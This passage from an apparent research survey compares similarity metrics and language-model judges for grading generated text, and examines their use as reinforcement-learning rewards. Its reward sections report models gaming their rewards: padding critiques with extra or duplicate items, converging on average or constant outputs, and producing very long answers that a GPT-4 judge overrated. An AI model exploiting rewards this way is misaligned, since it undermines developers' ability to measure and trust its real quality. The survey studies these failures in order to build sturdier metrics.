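More recent studies show that agreement still varies greatly between tasks. In German law exams, students solve a case in a fixed order. They name the legal rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, collected 45 solutions to 15 such cases. People wrote 15 without AI and 15 with it, and language models wrote the rest. Three graders, who did not know where a solution came from, each gave it up to 100 points. The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini grade the solutions as a language-model judge, using the same criteria and an expert's solution as the reference. These are the Pearson correlations with the average human grade:

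| Scorer | Human-written (30) | Model-written (15) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | not available | 0.59 |
| MoverScore | 0.87 (7 solutions) | 0.85 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.53 (7 solutions) | −0.01 |
| Language-model judge | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Across all scored solutions, BLEU correlated with the grades at 0.70 and sentence embeddings at only 0.32. MoverScore, at 0.85, was the only embedding metric that did better than word overlap. These correlations cover a different number of solutions for different scorers. The right-hand column compares every scorer on the same 15 solutions, where sentence embeddings do even worse.

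With 15 solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.95 for MoverScore and from 0.29 to 0.89 for BLEU. There is therefore good evidence that MoverScore outperforms sentence embeddings, but not that it outperforms BLEU.

Nagl and colleagues also scored 12 models' solutions to 581 published exam cases. No human grades were available, so the language-model judge served as the standard. BERTScore's correlation with the judge was only 0.37 across individual texts, but the rank correlation was 0.97 when the 12 models were ranked by their average scores. As in the invented example, averaging cancelled out errors on individual texts, here with about 580 texts per model.

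### Feedback on student essays

*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give students the same writing advice as their instructors. Word overlap was almost useless for judging whether two comments matched in meaning. Two graduate students rated 120 pairs of short comments from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 4 (nearly the same point). "The story is a little choppy" and "I couldn't follow; why didn't she leave then?" get a 3, although they share almost no words. "This paragraph is great!" and "This paragraph is a little choppy" get a 0.

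The correlations with the average of the two raters were below 0.1 for BLEU and below 0.3 for BERTScore and two sentence encoders. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did much better, but its results depended heavily on the text placed before each comment. Its highest correlation, 0.67, came from adding the prefix "Semantic content of instructor feedback on a student-written paragraph:". The prefix probably makes the vector depend more on the advice and less on the wording. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues chose this prefix using the same 120 pairs, so the correlation may be a little lower on new comments.

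### Conversations

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared twelve metrics on conversations written by professional writers, such as one in which an advisor helps a student choose a major. The conversations averaged about 11 turns. At each turn, a language model wrote its own continuation, and five people rated how closely its content matched the writer's version.

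The researchers repeated the test on two other datasets. For LLM Arena, a collection of chatbot conversations, the reference was the model reply that most people had preferred. Topical-Chat contains conversations between people about set topics. The table shows some of the correlations with the content ratings:

| Scorer | Writers' conversations | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of text embeddings | **0.58** | 0.41 | 0.40 |
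| BERTScore F1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | **0.49** | 0.33 |
| Judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | **0.57** |
| Judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Judge, scale from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

A different kind of scorer leads in each column. The comparison between the judges and the other metrics is approximate, because Subasic and colleagues used different correlation measures for numerical scores, categories and yes-or-no answers.

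The human ratings were also noisy. Cohen's kappa between raters was 0.33, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

### Why the results differ

Word-overlap metrics work better when answers require fixed terminology. A good solution to a German exam case must cite the right sections of the law and use established definitions, which will also appear in the reference. An instructor can criticize a choppy story in countless ways, so a good comment may share few words with the reference. Liu and colleagues suspect the opposite problem in technical support, because a correct reply contains specific technical words that the models of 2016 rarely produced.

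But shared terminology isn't enough if the grade depends on one small detail. Nagl and colleagues also had models answer 531 short legal questions with yes or no and a brief reason. A correct decision was worth up to 40 of the 100 points, but the decision is a single word, so getting it wrong may barely change a similarity score. MoverScore's correlation with the judge fell from 0.62 on the 15 exam cases to 0.12 on these answers, and BLEU's fell from 0.58 to 0.13.

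Length can help word-overlap metrics and hurt those that compare single vectors. In a solution of a thousand words, a few chance matches matter little, so word overlap becomes more stable. Word overlap may also partly measure effort, since a short solution usually covers fewer of the issues. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the correlations between word overlap and the human grades weakened but did not disappear. A single vector has to summarize the entire solution. All the solutions to a case deal with the same facts and laws, so their vectors may be similar even if their arguments differ in quality.

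The spread of quality affects every correlation. Suppose a metric's score is the human grade plus a random error. If the grades have a standard deviation of s and the errors one of e, the correlation is

s/√(s² + e²)

The same error of 10 points gives a correlation of 0.89 if the grades have a standard deviation of 20, but only 0.45 if the standard deviation is 5. A test that includes very good and very bad texts therefore produces higher correlations than a comparison of similar systems, even when the metric is equally accurate. The legal solutions varied widely because laypeople, trainee lawyers, and both weak and strong models wrote them. Subasic and colleagues included random replies and paraphrases of the human reply, which probably raised the correlations for similarity metrics. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Liu and colleagues also included random and human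 replies, and the metrics still did badly.

The question graders answer can matter even more. In the story study, ROUGE-L had correlations of 0.75 and −0.14 with two ratings of the same endings. Older findings on other aspects of quality are inconsistent. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, reports that Stent and colleagues found in 2005 that metrics were better at measuring adequacy than fluency, while Reiter and Belz found in 2009 that most metrics correlated more strongly with fluency than with accuracy.

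Similarity to a reference is least informative when graders are judging some other quality. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from stories and articles and had 20 models fill the gap. They used a language-model judge to grade qualities such as coherence and informativeness, and similarity metrics to compare each result with the missing text. A sentence can fill the gap well without resembling the original. With a brief instruction, Gemma-2-2B had the highest average grade, 4.02 out of 5, while Mistral-small had the highest average similarity but a grade of only 3.69.

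By contrast, the writers' conversations in the study by Subasic and colleagues had a practical goal, which limited the range of good replies. When GPT-4o answered the same prompt twice, it judged its two answers similar in content in 93% of cases for these conversations and 74% for open-ended questions. This helps explain why embeddings reached 0.58 on the writers' conversations. However, the test measures variation within one model, and different people's replies may vary more.

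### Language-model judges on the same texts

Language-model judges had the clearest advantage on the essay comments. When prompted with the raters' guidelines, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correlated with the average human score at 0.81 and GPT-5.1 at 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the best embedding result. The small GPT-5 nano reached only 0.60, so a judge is not always better than an embedding model.

Gemini agreed with the two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' average, while the raters had a correlation of 0.76 with each other. The higher figure doesn't mean that Gemini was better than a person, because an average of two raters is less noisy than one rater and so is easier to correlate with. If the raters' scores varied equally, a correlation of 0.81 with their average corresponds to about 0.76 with each rater.

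The judge of the story completions also agreed moderately with people. On 300 completions, its grades had average rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 with two human raters' grades. The main experiment relied on this judge, so the finding that similarity metrics fail to capture quality is less certain than if people had graded all the completions.

On the legal exams, the judge led BLEU by 0.06 on the human-written solutions and trailed it by the same amount on the model-written ones. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of such small samples. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether any of six judges could replace a human grader. To pass, a judge had to come about as close to the other graders' opinions as the person it would replace. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 met this standard for three of the five graders, which was enough to pass. No judge passed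 on the model-written solutions, which are the kind of text a judge usually has to grade. Even the two passes are tentative, because each grader marked only 7 to 21 solutions.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. GPT-5.4-mini was almost perfectly calibrated on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave model-written solutions 18 points more than the human graders did, and Qwen3.5-397B gave them 17 more. On the same set of model solutions, the six judges' pass rates ranged from 58% for Opus 4.7 to 88% for Qwen. They still ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order, and each ranking had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the main judge's. A judge's absolute grades therefore need calibration, much as raw BERTScores need a baseline.

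A judge's grades can also vary between runs. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same model solutions three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Human grades varied much more. The highest and lowest of the three human grades differed by 24 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14.

Small changes to the prompt can matter more than repetition. In the conversation study, asking the yes-or-no judge to explain its answer lowered its correlation from 0.40 to 0.23 on the writers' conversations and from 0.57 to 0.29 on Topical-Chat. Subasic and colleagues describe their judges as reference-free, which would put the judges at a disadvantage because the human raters compared each reply with a reference. But using the human raters' instructions lowered the judges' scores further.

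The judges also did worse where people disagreed. On the scale from 1 to 5, the judge matched the most common human rating 63% of the time when all five raters agreed, but only 34% of the time when at most two agreed. Some of these apparent errors are probably cases without a clear right answer.

Batching can reduce the cost of using a language-model judge. The guidelines for comparing essay comments are nearly 2,000 tokens long, so Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues put 50 pairs in each request instead of sending the guidelines with every pair. This reduced the guidelines' share to about 40 tokens per pair without noticeably lowering agreement with people. A few replies from Gemini had an invalid format, so the program had to request them again.

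### Where similarity metrics still have an advantage

An embedding metric needs no long instructions, and with a fixed network and settings it always gives the same text the same score, which makes it useful for frequent checks during development. A weak per-text correlation may be acceptable for these checks if the metric's average scores rank systems well, as BERTScore's did on the 581 exam cases. The developer first has to confirm that the averages rank systems well on the task in question, preferably using systems of similar quality.

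References can also help in scoring individual texts. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems, but standard reference-based metrics did better at scoring individual segments. Reference-based metrics include more than similarity metrics, since some learn from human ratings. Even so, the result shows that a language-model judge isn't always the better choice when a good reference exists.

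Subasic and colleagues trained several models to predict the human ratings from the scores of all twelve metrics, including the judges. On content, a linear regression trained only on the writers' conversations reached 0.59 on those conversations, 0.50 on LLM Arena and 0.58 on Topical-Chat. These figures are almost the same as those of the best single metric on each dataset. Because that metric was different for each dataset, combining the scores helps developers who don't know in advance which metric will work best.

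A random forest, which is a more flexible combination, reached 0.63 on the writers' conversations but only 0.23 and 0.32 on the other two datasets. The linear regression's correlation with ratings of style also dropped, from 0.50 on the writers' conversations to 0.28 on LLM Arena, while ROUGE-1 alone reached 0.51. A combination of metrics therefore needs human grades from each new task, as a single metric does.

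## Similarity scores as training rewards

Developers also use similarity scores to train systems. Ordinary gradient-based training can't raise such a score directly, because text consists of separate words that can't be changed by small amounts. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the score as a reward. The system writes several outputs, the metric scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

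In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the system writes a group of outputs for each prompt. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, give the central formula. If output i has the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If four answers have BERTScores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.89, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rescaling BERTScore with a fixed baseline would not change these advantages, because the constants cancel out. A narrow range of scores is therefore not a problem in itself, but GRPO also magnifies differences that are only noise.

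### Summarizers trained with different rewards

Clark and colleagues used an older method to train summarizers on about 287,000 news articles. They first trained a network to predict human summaries word by word, then continued training with one of four rewards: ROUGE-L; a similarity based on Word Mover's Distance; Sentence Mover's Similarity (SMS), which moves whole sentences; or S+WMS, which moves both words and sentences.

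For each article, the network wrote one summary ỹ by always choosing the most probable next word and another, ŷ, by sampling. With r as the reward, the loss is

(r(ỹ) − r(ŷ)) × Σ_t log p(ŷ_t)

If the sampled summary has the higher reward, the bracketed term is negative, so reducing the loss makes that summary more probable. Training on the reward alone can make summaries less readable, so Clark and colleagues mixed this loss with the original word-prediction loss.

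Three people then compared each of 100 summaries from the ROUGE-L model with one from another model, giving 300 votes per comparison. The table shows which summary they preferred overall, along with each model's automatic scores:

| Reward | Votes for this model | Votes for ROUGE-L model | No difference | ROUGE-L score | SMS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | not rated | not rated | 34.0 | 90.1 |
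| ROUGE-L | – | – | – | 34.4 | 86.5 |
| Word Mover's Distance | 160 | 108 | 32 | 35.0 | 95.7 |
| SMS | 179 | 85 | 36 | **35.3** | **96.7** |
| S+WMS | 179 | 84 | 37 | 34.2 | 91.1 |

All three alternatives clearly beat ROUGE-L. The SMS model also won on avoiding repetition, by 144 votes to 64, and had a higher ROUGE-L score than the model trained on ROUGE-L. But the automatic scores didn't predict people's preferences well, since the S+WMS model did equally well with voters despite much lower scores.

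Nobody compared the summaries with those of the network trained without a reward, so the votes show that SMS is a better reward than ROUGE-L, but not that it improved the summarizer. The SMS model also wrote that Priscilla Presley would "tie the knot" at a Las Vegas chapel, where she was only going to be a witness. A sentence-level score can easily miss this kind of factual error.

### Why a good score can be a bad reward

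A metric's correlation with human grades describes only the outputs used to measure it. A trick for raising the score that appears in one of 100,000 ordinary outputs has no visible effect on the correlation. But if the system happens to produce an output with that trick during training and gets a high reward, the trick becomes more common.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two such tricks. A model was trained to write critiques and rewarded for their similarity to human critiques. When the reward was recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, because an extra one might match a human point and could not lower recall. The reward rose while benchmark results fell. When the reward was F1, the model eventually repeated identical critiques.

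Best-match scores like BERTScore's have the same weakness if copies keep the same vector. Suppose one critique matches a human point at 0.9 and two others match at 0.5, so precision is 0.63. Adding seven copies of the first critique raises precision to 0.82 and leaves recall unchanged. *O²-Searcher* (2025) also uses an F1 score, which it calculates from cosine similarities between the findings in an answer and those in the reference. It adds a separate reward for findings that differ from each other.

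Comparing each output with many references creates a different incentive. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, trained a model to write artificial documents resembling a private collection that the model never saw. The reward was the average cosine with all the private documents. If x is the output's vector, y_i are the document vectors, all with length 1, and ȳ is the average of the y_i, then

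(1/n) × Σ_i cos(x, y_i) = |ȳ| × cos(x, ȳ)

Since |ȳ| is the same for every output, the highest reward goes to text that resembles the average document, and variety earns nothing.

They tested this on abstracts of medical papers, without the noise that normally protects privacy. To measure usefulness, they trained two small networks on the artificial abstracts and checked how often each predicted the next token of a real one:

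| Reward | Similarity to the collection | GPT-2 accuracy | Small BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Similarity only | **0.56** | 36.9% | 16.3% |
| Similarity, with a prompt check | 0.47 | **38.3%** | **17.5%** |

The real abstracts had an average similarity of 0.54, so the second model's output was closer to the collection than the collection's own documents were. Even so, it was less useful than the third model's output. The third model received no reward if its document had the wrong length or if a language-model judge classified it as not following the prompt. The prompts contained different technical terms, so requiring the model to follow them probably also preserved variety. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model didn't solve the problem in early tests, because it kept the model from learning to imitate the collection.

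### Constant and mismatched outputs

A system can also earn credit while ignoring its input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, studied programs that try to recover the words a person is hearing from magnetic signals produced by the brain. They scored four fixed outputs that made no use of the signal. The word error rate is the number of word changes needed to reach the reference, divided by the reference's length:

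| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 0.953 |
| "the" | 0.826 | 0.965 |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 0.997 |

An earlier study reported a BERTScore of about 0.84 for a real decoder, which is lower than the score for "the the". A score of 0.84 alone is therefore not evidence that the decoder recovered anything from the brain. This comparison doesn't prove that the decoder failed, though, because the two studies may have used different sentences or settings.

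This suggests two controls for any similarity metric. The first is to score several constant outputs, such as a stock reply or a pair of common words, against every reference. The second is to score the system's own outputs against the wrong references, as Krishnappa and colleagues did with the Reddit answers. The drop in the average score measures how much of the original score depends on matching the right prompt. The first control is especially important when the metric is used as a reward, because a system can learn to produce the same output for every prompt. A zero point based on the scores of unrelated human sentences may be too low to reveal this problem, since a constant output can score above it.

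Zhang and colleagues also replaced the input with noise. In one setup, a decoder ranked the correct next token first 90.6% of the time with real signals and 66.3% of the time with random noise. It did this well on noise because the length of the recording helped to identify the sentence. With recordings of equal length, the figures fell to 5.1% and 1.5%. A summarizer could be tested the same way by giving it a meaningless article as long as the original.

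### Statistical and strategic alignment

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for a metric. A metric is statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings. It is strategically aligned if removing relevant information lowers the score and changes that add no relevant information don't raise it. A metric can meet the first requirement on ordinary texts but fail the second when someone tries to raise the score.

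One remedy is to compare the candidate x with its own reference y and also with an unrelated reference y⁻, taken from another task:

score = T(x, y) − T(x, y⁻)

Here T measures agreement between two texts. In one version, a language model judges whether they describe the same item. Under a plain similarity score, adding "the paper is well written" to a peer review may raise the reward because many reviews contain similar praise. The contrast subtracts the candidate's agreement with an unrelated review, y⁻, from its agreement with the matching review, y. A constant output scores exactly 0 on average because y and y⁻ come from the same pool of references.

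Xu and colleagues also propose a version that splits both references into single statements and checks which ones the candidate supports. Suppose a candidate review supports three of four statements from its own reference and one of four from the unrelated one. If the score is the difference between these shares, it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Adding generic remarks that support one more statement in each reference leaves the score at 0.5.

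The theory behind these metrics uses mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. Rewriting a candidate without new information about the reference cannot increase the mutual information between them. A real metric only estimates this quantity, but if its average error is at most ε for every kind of rewriting, no rewriting can raise the average score by more than 2ε. This condition is hard to meet because training may find unusual texts on which the estimate is badly wrong.

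The tests covered peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Xu and colleagues weakened texts by, for example, deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict, and counted how often the score failed to fall significantly. They also tried to inflate scores by adding filler, rephrasing, or turning "a reasonable approach" into "a groundbreaking contribution", and counted significant increases. The correlations are ranges over four datasets:

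| Metric | Correlation with people | Weakened texts missed (of 37 tests) | Inflated scores (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Contrast, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | **0** |
| Contrast, single statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | **3** | **0** |
| BERTScore | −0.13 to 0.25 | not tested | not tested |

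The judges agreed most closely with people but were easy to manipulate. The contrast itself seems to protect the contrastive metrics from manipulation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 could be manipulated in 20 of 30 tests as an ordinary judge but in none as part of those metrics.

An insensitive metric can also pass the manipulation tests, and the whole-text version is fairly insensitive. It missed reversed verdicts in two of the three peer-review datasets, probably because a positive and a negative review still describe the same paper. The single-statement version is more convincing because it also detected most of the weakened texts.

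Some of the judges' apparent failures may be reasonable, because some answers were weakened by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write new ones from limited context, such as the question alone, and a new answer could be better than the original. Xu and colleagues also didn't train any system on these metrics. They tested a fixed list of changes, but a system in training can discover others, so they recommend testing metrics against a program that searches for ways to raise the score.

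### Rewards for explanations and headlines

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used a similar contrast to train a model that explains answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Their similarity reward is proportional to

cos(x, y) − cos(x, ȳ)

where ȳ is the average vector of texts from the dataset. Unlike a fixed baseline, the second term doesn't cancel out in GRPO, because it differs between outputs. It removes the advantage of sounding like an average explanation. Separate rewards checked the final answer and the format. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same formula to train a model to preserve the meaning of consensus statements when someone inserts malicious instructions, with an average over 3,000 statements as ȳ.

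Three language-model judges compared the explanations in pairs, and Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained with the similarity reward scored 1,554, compared with 1,507 for the one trained with ROUGE-L, 1,481 for the one trained with a language-model judge, and 1,467 for the original model. The lead over ROUGE-L corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons between the two. Accuracy was practically the same for all three rewards, at 0.58. No humans rated the explanations.

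*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a cosine reward with ordinary training on reference texts and found that the better method depended on the task. For Tibetan headlines, a GPT-5.2 judge preferred the model trained with the cosine reward in 51% of cases and the other in 35%. For translation between Tibetan and Chinese, it preferred ordinary training by 59% to 34%. Imitating one reference is probably less useful for headlines because a headline can be good in many ways. The cosine reward also had to be combined with a check on the output's language. Without one, the model often mixed Tibetan with Chinese, since the encoder places a sentence and its translation close together.

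### Failures with BERTScore, and a surprise from BLEU

Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to answer open-ended questions, using a different reward each time. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers graded the larger model's answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them:

| Reward | GPT-4, smaller model | GPT-4, larger model | People, larger model | Words per answer, larger model |
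|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | **3.36** | 258 |
| General reward model | **3.79** | **3.99** | 2.55 | 710 |

Training with BERTScore as the reward greatly lowered the smaller model's GPT-4 ratings and hardly changed the larger model's human grades. When asked to sort AI technologies into categories, for example, models trained with BERTScore or ROUGE-L often defined each technology instead. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak because these rewards changed little during training. But GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so a likelier problem is that BERTScore often ranked the answers within a group incorrectly.

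PrefBERT, the paper's own small network, also compares an answer with a reference, but it was trained on about 19,000 rated answers. It did best with the human graders, though only by a small margin. The general reward model, which uses no reference, encouraged very long answers. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest grades and people gave them the lowest, so an automated judge can have the same weakness that a system learns to exploit in its reward model.

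BERTScore also failed as a training signal in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity. Training on examples classed as better or worse by BERTScore hardly changed the model's BERTScore, and its reconstructions preserved slightly less of the gist and the details. When a language-model judge classed the examples instead, the reconstructions preserved more of the gist and the details, but their BERTScore fell.

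A reward based on word overlap can also work. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used plain BLEU to train models to follow instructions, and human evaluators found the results about as good as those from trained reward models. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) later reported that a strong reward model surpassed this approach on chat and creative writing. Still, BLEU's success shows that a gain from an embedding reward may come partly from reinforcement learning with good references, not only from the embeddings. Experiments with embedding rewards therefore need a word-overlap reward for comparison.
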